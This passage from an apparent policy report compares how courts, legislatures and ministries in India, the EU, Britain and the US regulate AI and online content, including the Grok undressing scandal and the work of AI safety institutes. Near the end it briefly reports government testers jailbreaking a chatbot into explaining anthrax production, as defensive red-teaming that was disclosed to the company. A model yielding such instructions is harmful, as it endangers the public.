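Eight weeks later, MeitY issued an advisory asking platforms to share takedown notices with the users affected. The timing suggests that the ruling influenced it, though officials were also under pressure from the press. The advisory applies nationwide, while the ruling binds officials only in one high court's territory. However, Dahiya had made giving users a copy a legal requirement, and the ministry turned this into a request to companies.

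### Challenges that are still pending

The 2026 rules face several challenges, but the Supreme Court has slowed the most important ones. On 22 July it suspended four cases about the Sahyog portal in Karnataka and Bombay while it considered the government's request that it take them over. Kamra and a senior lawyer, Haresh Jagtiani, filed the Bombay petitions in 2025, before MeitY cut the time for obeying a takedown notice to three hours. The outcome still matters to that deadline, because if section 79(3)(b) gives officials no power to order removals, the three-hour limit would apply mainly to court orders.

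The government had not yet answered Kamra's petition. A week before the suspension, Benwal (2026) reported in *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond* that the judges had given the government a new deadline. After the suspension, the judges adjourned both petitions indefinitely, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*.

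The government's argument for moving the cases seems reasonable. It told the Supreme Court that Karnataka and Bombay had read the same 2015 precedent, *Shreya Singhal*, in opposite ways, leaving platforms and users unsure of the law. The Tech Trace's *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime* argues that the two courts were considering different clauses. Bombay ruled on what users may not post, and Karnataka ruled on how officials get posts removed. Even if the government is right about the conflict, the portal keeps running during the suspension, and nobody can argue against it in those courts.

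The Delhi High Court has newer cases about automated blocking. Since February, large platforms have had to use automated tools to find and remove material "exactly identical" to content already restricted under a legal order. On 19 November the court asked for responses to a petition from the legal news site LiveLaw, which had lost two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings, as LiveLaw (2026) reported. A few days later the youth wing of the opposition Congress party filed a petition alleging that Meta's system uses the name and photographs of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, as keywords for blocking posts.

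According to Jha's *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*, the blocked posts included birthday wishes and a wedding invitation to Gandhi. It's hard to see how a wedding invitation could be identical to anything an official had banned. If the allegation is true, Meta's filter removes more than the rule demands, and a judge could order a correction without changing the rule. But the rule may be partly to blame, because a platform risks its safe harbour by removing too little and usually risks nothing by removing too much.

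### Deepfake laws, agencies and police cameras

American judges have been willing to strike down AI rules made by elected legislators. In September 2024 California banned certain deceptive election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued the same day. The law allowed parody only with a label as large as the largest text in the video, which Kohls said would fill the screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law 15 days after the governor signed it, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He left in place a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only recordings.

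In August 2025 Mendez struck down the law for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He also struck down a second California law, which made large platforms remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. India's ministry had to drop a similar label size from its draft rules after public comment, so consultation and litigation can correct the same kind of mistake. Litigation leaves a gap, though, because the judge can't write a better law as a replacement.

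The Supreme Court has also changed how judges treat regulators. Under its 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can give weight to an agency's reasoning, and Congress can still expressly leave a matter to the agency's discretion.

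This matters for AI because agencies often stretch old statutes to cover new technology. After a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip a primary, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that a 1991 law on calls with an "artificial" voice covers AI-made voices. Judges will probably agree, because the word fits, but they no longer have to. In June 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that trial courts aren't bound by the commission's readings of that law.

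Supporters of *Loper Bright* say that the meaning of a statute shouldn't change with each administration. Net neutrality is their best example. The Federal Communications Commission adopted and repealed rules on equal treatment of internet traffic as party control changed, until a federal appeals court, applying *Loper Bright*, held in January 2025 that the commission lacked the power to impose them. Justice Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, argued that many gaps in statutes involve technical judgments, and that Congress would rather have experts fill them. At oral argument, she used a future AI statute as an example. If Congress wants a regulator to define "frontier model", it now has to say so clearly.

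In Britain's best-known case, the courts restrained police use of facial recognition. South Wales Police scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, while he was out shopping in December 2017, and again at a protest the following March. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The judges held that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

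The Court of Appeal didn't ban facial recognition, and it thought the intrusion on Bridges was proportionate to the benefits. In response to the ruling, the police wrote clearer limits into their own policies and kept using the technology. No specific statute followed, and the Home Office began consulting on one only in December 2025.

### Speed, expertise and who sues

Courts stop rules much faster than they make them. Mendez took 15 days to stop a rule and India's Supreme Court took one, while Getty waited almost three years for a judgment and Thomson Reuters almost five. But the speed of judicial review depends on interim orders. India's three-hour deadline has been in force since February because no court has suspended it, and the suspension in July helped the government instead.

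Judges' lack of technical training is a weakness. In June 2024 Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion in an air pollution case repeatedly referred to nitrous oxide (laughing gas) instead of nitrogen oxides. The Court corrected the opinion a day before it took interpretive authority away from agencies in *Loper Bright*. Expert witnesses don't always help. In a challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law, the state's expert, a Stanford professor who studies deception, submitted a statement citing articles that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge excluded the statement.

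On the other hand, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, which few of the committees described earlier did. Details of Anthropic's pirated library entered the public record because authors sued. Judges can also sometimes rule without settling the technical question. In the Bridges case, the software's maker wouldn't disclose its training data, so the court couldn't tell whether the system was biased. It ruled that the police had a duty to find out. That approach would also work for a hospital or benefits office that buys AI, but it would help less if a judge had to decide whether a frontier developer's safety tests were good enough.

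The third weakness, that courts see only the disputes people bring, looks the most serious in India. Government bodies asked platforms to remove 244,000 items between March and July 2026, and 82% of the requests came from the states (Mishra, 2026, *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months*). Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 in the same months of 2025 (Surya and Usmani, *Blocked, never told why*). The government attributes most removals over the past two years to fraud, child abuse material and crimes against women and children. An analysis by the Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital rights group, found that most of the content removed after this year's protests was political.

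Only a handful of those removals have reached a judge. Those suing are a comedian, news organisations, a political party's social media chief and a company owned by Elon Musk. Surya and Usmani describe a more typical user, Raman Kumar, whose Instagram video about caste and seats reserved for women disappeared without any clear reason or word of who had ordered it, which makes the order hard to challenge. The Punjab and Haryana ruling therefore matters beyond the one restored Facebook page, because users who receive the notice know whom to sue and on what ground.

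The cases that do reach court can also mislead judges. Frederick Schauer's "Do Cases Make Bad Law?" (2006) argues that judges tend to treat the dispute in front of them as typical when it may be unusual. Settlements distort the sample further, since a company can pay to settle a case it expects to lose and so avoid an unfavorable precedent.

Indian courts partly avoid this problem through public interest litigation, which lets people sue over harm they haven't suffered themselves. In Gujarat, Vikas Nair asked the High Court for a regulatory framework on AI deepfakes, especially those of public authorities. The court directed platforms to join the Sahyog portal. LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reports that X asked the court in August to change that direction. The Supreme Court then suspended this case as well, according to Roy in *Supreme Court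 stays Gujarat HC case on AI deepfakes*.

A judge who writes a general framework has to forecast, as a legislator does, and gives up the advantage of deciding on particular facts. Such a framework can still be better than no rules. In 1997 India's Supreme Court issued binding guidelines on sexual harassment at work because no statute covered it, and they stayed in force until Parliament passed one in 2013. In March 2026 the Court said it would set out principles for curbing misinformation online.

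## Which route is faster

Executives are faster than legislatures at turning a published draft into binding law. India's IT ministry, MeitY, took 111 days to get from draft to final rules on synthetic media, while the EU's AI Act took 1,198 days to get from proposal to entry into force. But a ministry can take years to publish a draft, and a statute can be in force for a year before companies have to obey its main provisions. The executive's lead therefore depends on the start and end dates chosen, and on some measures it disappears.

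### Four dates for each rule

Each rule's timeline has four dates: the trigger, which is the event or public promise that started the work; the first official text that outsiders can read; the first day the rule binds anyone; and the first day an authority can act against a company that breaks it. The table gives the number of days since the trigger in brackets.

| Rule | Trigger | First public text | Binds someone | Enforceable against companies |
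|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ruling on AI-voiced robocalls | 21 Jan 2024 | 8 Feb 2024 (18) | 8 Feb 2024 (18) | 8 Feb 2024 (18) |
| EU ban on "nudifier" AI | 3 Jan 2026 | 26 Mar 2026 (82) | 2 Dec 2026 (333) | 2 Dec 2026 (333) |
| US Take It Down Act | Early Oct 2023 | 18 Jun 2024 (about 260) | 19 May 2025 (about 595) | 19 May 2026 (about 960) |
| India's synthetic media rules | 7 Nov 2023 | 22 Oct 2025 (715) | 20 Feb 2026 (836) | 20 Feb 2026 (836) |
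| UK Online Safety Act | 8 Apr 2019 | 12 May 2021 (765) | 31 Jan 2024 (1,759) | 17 Mar 2025 (2,170) |
| EU AI Act | 16 Jul 2019 | 21 Apr 2021 (645) | 2 Feb 2025 (2,028) | 2 Aug 2025 (2,209) |
| India's AI advisory | 23 Feb 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 (7) | Never | Never |
| Indian committee's AI report | 9 Jan 2025 | 30 Mar 2026 (445) | Never | Never |

Some of the triggers are easy to date. The robocalls imitating President Biden went out on 21 January 2024, and the junior IT minister attacked Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi on 23 February. The Indian committee is timed from its first evidence session, and India's synthetic media rules from MeitY's first deepfake advisory, sent after the fake video of Rashmika Mandanna. The Online Safety Act began with a white paper and the AI Act with a promise, but both could reasonably be dated earlier.

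MeitY's rules first bound anyone 121 days after their text appeared, compared with 335 days for the Take It Down Act and 1,383 for the AI Act. The fairest comparison uses labelling, a duty that both India and the EU impose. The Commission's 2021 proposal included a duty to label deepfakes, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that this duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. That was 1,929 days after the proposal, about 16 times as long as MeitY took with its own labelling rule.

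Congress acted faster than the Indian ministry, measured from the incidents that prompted each to act. Fake nude pictures of Texas schoolgirls and the fake video of Mandanna appeared about a month apart in late 2023, and the American law took effect nine months before the Indian rules. But platforms didn't have to comply with the American law's main requirement until May 2026, so India was about four months faster if the measure is the time from the incident to when platforms had to comply. India also already required platforms to act within 24 hours on complaints about nudity or impersonation, so victims there had some protection in the meantime.

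The fastest binding act in the table came from a regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, which needed only 18 days because it was interpreting a 1991 statute instead of writing a new rule. The Indian advisory was faster, but it was not binding and lasted two weeks.

### The Take It Down Act

The Texas case involved a high school student who used AI to make fake nude pictures of his classmates. One of the girls and her mother took the matter to Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, who introduced a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on 18 June 2024. The bill would make it a crime to publish such images without consent and require platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the removal requirement.

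The Senate passed the bill on 3 December 2024 by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a recorded vote if no senator objects. House leaders then put it into a large year-end spending package, which collapsed after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package for reasons unrelated to the bill. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it on 16 January 2025. The Senate passed it again 28 days later, the House passed it 409 to 2 on 28 April, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

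The second attempt took 123 days from introduction to signature, only 12 more than MeitY needed between its draft and its final rules. So a legislature can move almost as fast as a ministry when it has a short bill, a finished text and almost no opposition, but few AI bills meet those conditions. Congress also chose to give platforms a year to prepare, which was as long as all its previous work on the bill.

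Starting the count in 2023 makes Congress look faster, though. In 2016, Representative Jackie Speier introduced a federal bill against publishing intimate images without consent. Counting from her bill, the law took almost nine years. AI made an old problem more common and politically urgent, but Congress had done nothing about it for years before that.

### How the EU made the AI Act

In July 2019, while seeking the presidency of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. The Commission instead used that time to produce a consultation paper, published in February 2020. It proposed the law on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set detailed duties for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and border control. Most other systems had few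 duties or none.

The European Parliament then spent months deciding which committee would handle the AI Act. In December 2021 it put its internal market and civil liberties committees jointly in charge, with Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache as rapporteurs. In March 2022, Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) reported that work on the substance had taken almost a year to begin and that seven committees were involved. Benifei and Tudorache published a draft report in April 2022, and MEPs proposed more than 3,000 amendments to it.

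National governments worked on their own version at the same time and agreed on it in the Council on 6 December 2022. The two lead committees voted on 11 May 2023. The full Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, on 14 June, 784 days after the proposal.

Negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission started the same day. They ended late on 8 December 2023, after a final session that ran over three days. The most difficult subjects were police use of facial recognition and the rules for general-purpose models. The last stage was mostly formal. Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council approved it on 21 May. It appeared in the EU's official journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August.

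The political argument over the EU AI Act was over by December 2023, but the Act took another 237 days to become law while lawyers checked the wording, translators produced it in 24 languages and the institutions held their votes. That is twice as long as India took to go from draft to notification. The EU could shorten this stage without giving up any deliberation. It could also shorten the first delay, which was over committee responsibilities.

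American lawmakers and experts still thought the AI Act too hasty and too narrow, according to Roll Call's *Europe’s approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US*, written in 2023 as the Council and Parliament were negotiating. Representative Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, complained that anything above low risk would need "a permission slip from the government". He also asked what would happen if a company retrained a licensed algorithm. These critics clearly wanted more from a legislature than speed.

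### General-purpose models and the case for waiting

The best argument that slowness can help is that the EU AI Act, if passed as proposed in 2021, would have had no separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, beyond a few transparency duties that covered chatbots and deepfakes. The proposal regulated AI by its use, and that approach is hard to apply to a model that can write a screenplay, screen job applicants and give medical advice.

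The Council first leaned towards leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act. Under a compromise text from November 2021, such a system would, in effect, not have been covered merely because somebody could put it to a high-risk use. France reversed this after taking over the Council's presidency in January 2022. The version that the Council agreed in December 2022 would have applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission. Most of this work came before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so legislators noticed the problem before the public did.

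ChatGPT still changed the result. According to Roll Call, some proposals in Parliament would have left generative AI out, while others would have treated it as high-risk, a label OpenAI and Google lobbied against. Parliament instead gave it separate duties, under which developers would have to design models to prevent illegal content, disclose AI-made material and publish summaries of their copyrighted training data. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models mostly regulate themselves through codes of conduct, and the talks nearly failed.

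The final compromise sets two levels of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some relief for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can use delegated legislation to adjust the threshold that identifies these models.

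If the EU had finished the Act in its usual time, it would probably have adopted it in late 2022 with weaker rules for the companies that build the most capable models, or none. The AI Office would then have little to enforce against those companies. A minister who had notified the 2021 text in 111 days would have missed this benefit of delay.

I don't think the argument carries over to slowness in general, because the timing was luck.

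ChatGPT arrived 588 days after the proposal, while the text could still be changed. The shift towards models that spend more computing time on each answer came after the text was settled. A legislature could also pass a law quickly and amend it later, so waiting is better only if amending is slow or politically hard.

### One scandal, four systems

In January 2026, India, the EU, Britain and the United States all faced the same harm within days. Users of X had found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. Because the same company's product caused the problem in all four places, differences in their responses should mostly reflect differences in their institutions.

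*Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) tracks the first responses from a Reuters report on 3 January. MeitY sent X a notice that day, which gave the company 72 hours, according to Republic World (2026). Ofcom demanded an explanation on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok and opened an investigation on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

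The United States was the slowest at the federal level. No agency had responded officially by 16 January, although on the 14th California's governor had asked the state's attorney general to investigate. On the 15th, a woman sued xAI, Grok's developer, in New York after users altered pictures of her.

The Indian ministry acted first, two days before Ofcom's first demand and 23 days before the Commission opened its formal investigation. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Nobody can tell which government caused the change, because X was facing all of them at once, and Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok. The episode is also of limited use for comparing the governments' responses, because a quick response in one country may have protected victims in the others.

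The regulators sent these first letters under existing laws. MeitY relied on a statute from 2000, Ofcom on the Online Safety Act, and the Commission on the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Britain and the EU could respond within days because they had already spent years legislating.

Reaching decisions took much longer. Ofcom found on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, so it could pursue only X. By 14 October, 284 days after the Reuters report, Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content, which its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says would let the case move faster, but it had not issued even a provisional finding. The Commission's case was still undecided in early December. An earlier EU case took 718 days, from its opening on 18 December 2023 to a €120 million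 fine on 5 December 2025, according to Politis' *'X' Rated*. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come in January 2028.

Vergnolle thinks the EU may need to enforce its existing laws more than it needs new ones. X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and none mentioned Grok. She also notes that the US administration is pressing Europe to enforce less, so the Commission's pace may reflect diplomacy as well as procedure.

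New rules took effect in a different order, starting with Britain's. Parliament had made it a crime to create such images in a law passed in June 2025, but the offence could not take effect until ministers brought it into force, in early February 2026. MeitY's synthetic media rules took effect on 20 February, 48 days after the Reuters report. The American duty on platforms began on 19 May, 136 days after the report. The EU's ban on nudifiers, AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, came last, 333 days after the report.

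But of the four rules, only the EU's ban was not already finished or in draft before the scandal. On 19 November 2025 the Commission had proposed a bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to postpone some of the AI Act's duties. MEPs added the ban to it in amendments that the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) dates to 26 March. Member states' comments, collected by the Council of the EU, show that Finland feared new prohibitions would delay the whole bill, while Ireland supported this one. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

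Finland's fear did not come true. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties it was meant to postpone would have applied. The EU's legislature took 205 days from the scandal to put the law into force, then gave companies another 128 days to comply.

The ban's first day shows why the date a rule becomes binding is a poor measure of a route's speed. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy that morning. He and a colleague uploaded an AI-generated picture to ten sites, and none rejected it because of its content. Accepting the picture may not have broken any rule, since the person in it wasn't real, but the sites' main safeguard seemed to be a box for users to tick.

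The same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, though it did so under the Digital Services Act. Under the new ban, authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

### How long rules usually take

A few famous rules can mislead, so data on many laws are useful. According to EU figures for the ordinary legislative procedure, laws that Parliament and Council agreed at first reading between 2014 and 2019 took about a year and a half on average from proposal to adoption, and the minority that needed a second reading took more than three years. The AI Act was agreed at first reading but took over three years, about twice the average, while the Omnibus took eight months.

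American agencies aren't obviously faster than Congress. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied 16 rules from four agencies. They took about four years on average from the start of work to the final rule, ranging from one year to nearly 14. The sample was small and leaned towards important rules. The political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied a much broader set in 2010 and found little evidence that procedural requirements had seriously slowed agencies. Most rules are minor, and agencies finish those quickly.

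These figures are hard to compare with the EU's because they start at different points. The American auditors counted the years of work before an agency published a proposal, while the European figures leave out the Commission's preparation. Adding the 645 days between von der Leyen's promise and the proposal would make the AI Act look considerably slower.

An average for Congress would mean little, since it enacts only one or two of every hundred bills that its members introduce.

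Regulators face a further delay after a statute passes. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told MPs in October that writing the codes of practice under the Online Safety Act had taken a year and a half (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). In September, eight months after the Grok scandal, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

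### When ministers are late

Ministers also miss deadlines, and since nobody can force them to publish a draft, their delays attract less attention than a stalled bill does. In November 2023, for example, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the government would draft new regulations on deepfakes within weeks. MeitY published the draft synthetic media rules almost two years later. It then finalised them in 111 days, but that stage took less than a seventh of the time since the first advisory.

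India's work on AI and copyright has gone more slowly. The commerce ministry's department for industry and internal trade set up a committee on 28 April 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights*. The committee's first working paper came out 224 days later, on 8 December, and proposed a compulsory blanket licence that would let developers train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access. A senior official said a second paper, on whether copyright can protect AI-generated work, would follow in about two months.

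The second paper from the Indian government's committee on AI and copyright had not been prepared by 4 October 2026, 300 days after the first, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Even if the papers had been on time, they would only have been advice, and legislation would still have had to follow.

An Indian court ruled provisionally on whether training a language model infringes copyright before the government made a rule. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, and by early August 2026 Justice Amit Bansal had refused to block ChatGPT. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call this the first Indian decision on the question. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that the judge disagreed with the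 committee's paper and thought that needing licences from many sources would make developing language models uneconomic. The ruling took about 20 months and decided only whether to grant an injunction, so ANI's case continues.

MeitY has since missed another date. Vaishnaw announced on 8 October that a consultation paper would be out within a month. On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late and that the ministry attributed the delay to those developments. Rapid change in the technology is the usual argument for letting ministers make the rules, but here the ministry gave it as a reason for delay.

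### What a fair measure would count

Comparisons that favour ministers usually start timing at the draft and include only the rules that ministers finished. In an invented example, a ministry starts ten rules and completes four, each in 100 days, while a legislature starts ten bills and completes six, each in 400 days. The ministry is four times faster on the rules it finished, but after two years the legislature has produced more law. The real completion rate for bills in Congress is far lower than in this example, but nobody publishes an equivalent rate for ministries that counts the rules they promise and then drop.

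Medical researchers routinely deal with this by following every patient from a fixed starting point and counting those who haven't yet recovered as unfinished cases instead of leaving them out. Researchers comparing the two routes could likewise follow every promised rule and every introduced bill, and report what share of each had become binding after one year, two years and so on. The comparison would then include slow cases such as India's long-planned replacement for the IT Act and Britain's AI bill.

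The clock should start when the harm becomes public, using the same test for every country, such as the first report by a major news agency. It should stop when a company first has to change what it does. Companies' preparation time needs its own column because it doesn't depend on the route. India's rules took effect ten days after notification, which is part of the reason they look quick, but a small developer might not see the short notice as an advantage.

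Delegated rules are fast partly because the statute authorizing them already exists. MeitY could act in 2026 because Parliament had passed the IT Act in 2000, and the FCC could rule in 18 days because Congress had legislated in 1991. It would be unfair to count all the time spent passing an old statute against each new rule made under it. But where no suitable power exists, as with Ofcom and xAI, the executive has to wait for the legislature.

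To settle the question, researchers would need to trace perhaps 30 harms like the Grok images through about 20 countries, recording the four dates in the same way and including failures. They could then compare the two routes within each country, which removes most of the differences in politics and courts. Election periods would help because legislatures stop work for reasons unrelated to the harm, while ministers and regulators mostly carry on. If executives imposed binding rules on companies sooner only in those months, their advantage would come from the legislative calendar. If the gap lasted all year and remained after counting abandoned drafts, executive rulemaking would be the faster route.

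## Who has the technical knowledge

A rule written quickly can still require something that no company can do. Whoever writes a requirement to label AI video has to know how the tools make a video and where they could put a mark, what developers and platforms can build at a reasonable cost, and how people will remove the mark. Published research explains much of how the tools work. Companies know best what they can build, but they have reasons to slant their answers. Finding out how people will evade a rule takes staff who are good at breaking systems and have access to them.

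Officials usually know more about AI than legislators do, as advocates of ministerial rules say, but a legislature may not need to match them. In the model from the earlier sections, where *ω* is the fact that the House doesn't know, the House's loss is about 0.083 if it guesses and 0.04 if it hands the decision to an informed minister who wants labels 0.2 stricter.

Suppose instead that the House has a research office that shares its aims but can tell it only whether *ω* lies in the upper or lower half of its range. The House sets its policy for the middle of that half, and its expected loss falls to (1/2)²/12, or about 0.021. It does better than it would with the minister unless the minister's preferred rule is within about 0.14 of its own. So even a modest advisory office, such as the US Congress used to have, could help a legislature a lot, provided it is honest.

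### The office that Congress closed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because members didn't want to rely on the executive branch's scientists in disputes over supersonic aircraft and missile defence. Six senators and six representatives governed it, with equal numbers from each party. By 1995 it had 190 employees and a budget of just under $22 million, and it produced around 50 publications a year, according to the American Institute of Physics report *On the Edge* (1995).

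In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted to use lie detectors much more widely on federal employees, and a House committee chairman asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then Congress's technical advisory agency, whether the machines worked. OTA's 1983 review found some evidence for using them in criminal investigations and very little for screening staff. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them to screen job applicants. Legislators now face a similar question about software marketed as able to detect emotions or AI-written text.

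The Republicans who won the House in 1994 had promised to cut congressional staff, and OTA closed in September 1995. Critics had also complained that its assessments often took well over a year, so some arrived after the vote they were meant to inform. Closing it saved little. OTA's last full budget was worth $37 million in 2019 dollars, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) received $589 million in 2019.

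Congress later gave GAO part of OTA's job. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) counts 16 technology assessments by GAO between 2002 and 2019, less than one a year. OTA's output is not quite comparable because it also included background papers. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* notes that people disagreed about whether GAO's work was as good as OTA's. In 2019 GAO formed a science and technology team with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. The team had more than 100 staff within two years. However, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress* warns that it still has to work within GAO's risk-averse culture.

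Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. House appropriators included $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left it out. *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (Harvard Ash Center, 2024) considers expanding GAO's team, reviving OTA under new procedures, or doing both. It favors doing both, with each body specializing in different work.

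Research on legislative capacity offers more evidence about legislatures' power than about the technical quality of their rules. The political scientists Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower found in 2016 that American presidents issued fewer executive orders when the other party controlled Congress, but only after Congress had built up its staff and budgets in the 1940s. This suggests that expertise helps a legislature restrain the executive, but it doesn't show that well-staffed committees write more workable rules. In a 2017 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, only about a quarter of senior congressional aides were very satisfied with their access to nonpartisan policy expertise.

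Some members know the subject themselves. Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act, has a master's degree in AI, and Representative Don Beyer, one of the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, enrolled in a master's program in machine learning while in Congress. But both could lose their seats at the next election, so they can't substitute for an office.

### Advisers in London, Brussels and Delhi

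Britain's Parliament has had a small version of the US Office of Technology Assessment since 1989. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has perhaps two dozen staff and serves both houses. Its main product is the POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages. Staff write each one after interviewing researchers, officials and companies, then send it to outside experts for review. The office published one on interpretable machine learning in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. MPs can learn from these notes what a technique does and where experts disagree, but the office has no laboratory and doesn't test AI models.

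The European Parliament has far more help. Its research service, set up in 2013, has about 300 staff, who write briefings on pending laws and check the Commission's impact assessments. A panel of MEPs also commissions longer studies from universities and institutes. In July 2021, before Parliament had decided which committees would lead on the AI Act, the panel published a study of deepfakes that covered how people can evade detection software.

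India's committees have the least technical knowledge. The Lok Sabha Secretariat officials who organise their hearings and draft their reports are mostly generalists, and PRS Legislative Research has long argued that committees need specialist research staff. MPs have no publicly funded policy researchers of their own, though a PRS fellowship places a few dozen young graduates with them for a year at a time. The IT committee could therefore do little to check what ministries told it about AI, and its only witnesses from outside government were an industry association and a cloud company.

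The gap between legislatures and executives may grow. The University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance* argues that governments are adopting AI for analysis and decisions faster than parliaments are, which will make ministries harder to scrutinise. It offers no measurements, but the argument is plausible, because a ministry that can have AI read 10,000 consultation responses overnight has an advantage over a committee whose clerks have to read them.

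### Inside the safety institutes

Since 2023, governments have put most of their new technical expertise into AI safety institutes and similar offices.

| | Britain's AI Security Institute | America's CAISI | EU AI Office | India's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | More than 100 technical staff | Small team, no permanent head | 125 staff in late 2025, target 140 | Researchers at partner institutions |
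| Money | £66 million a year | About $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget | Part of 205 million rupees for safe and trusted AI |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it by law | No legal right |
| Figures from | AI Security Institute | ABC News | Gardhouse and colleagues | Parliamentary committee |

Britain's institute has the strongest record of technical work. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by the time DSIT, then Britain's technology department, published its 2025–26 report. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes staff sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it explained how to make anthrax. They got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and told the company how they had done it. No parliamentary committee has this direct knowledge of how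 people evade safeguards.

Staff at the institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, or more in senior posts. That is generous for the civil service, though many turned down far more from AI companies. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

Even so, companies don't tell the UK AI Security Institute how they train their models, and it can't make them share anything. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access resumed after 17 days and concludes that the institute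 can no longer take access for granted.

The American centre is much closer to the leading companies but has about an eighth of the British budget. NIST, its parent agency, reported $11 million in funding for the centre in *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) and planned to raise this to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million and calls that inadequate. At a January hearing, Obernolte suggested that the centre needed close to $100 million a year, and the White House science director agreed that it could use more (FedScoop, 2026).

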